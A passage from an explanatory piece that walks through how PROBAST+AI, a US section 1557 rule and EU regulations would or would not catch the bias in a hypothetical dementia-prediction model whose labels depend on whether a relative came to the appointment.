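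PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge a model's quality and risk of bias by examining its participants and data sources, predictors, outcome and analysis. Among other things, readers check whether the predictors are available when the model is used and whether researchers determined the outcome in a similar way for everyone. The dementia label would do badly on the second point if doctors mainly assess patients whose relatives request it. Neither guideline is a law, and neither requires a developer to edit notes or retrain the model without a suspect phrase.

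Since May 2025, a US rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act has required health care organisations that receive federal funding to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The dementia program would probably come under the rule because it uses age, but the list doesn't include having a relative at an appointment, so it wouldn't direct the hospital's attention to the phrase.

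The European Union's AI Act goes further on training data by requiring developers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to examine their data for biases that could affect people's health or lead to discrimination. As of 2026, these requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. Existing EU medical device rules already require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. But a manufacturer that monitored the dementia program using only diagnosis codes would still miss the 60 undiagnosed people who came alone.
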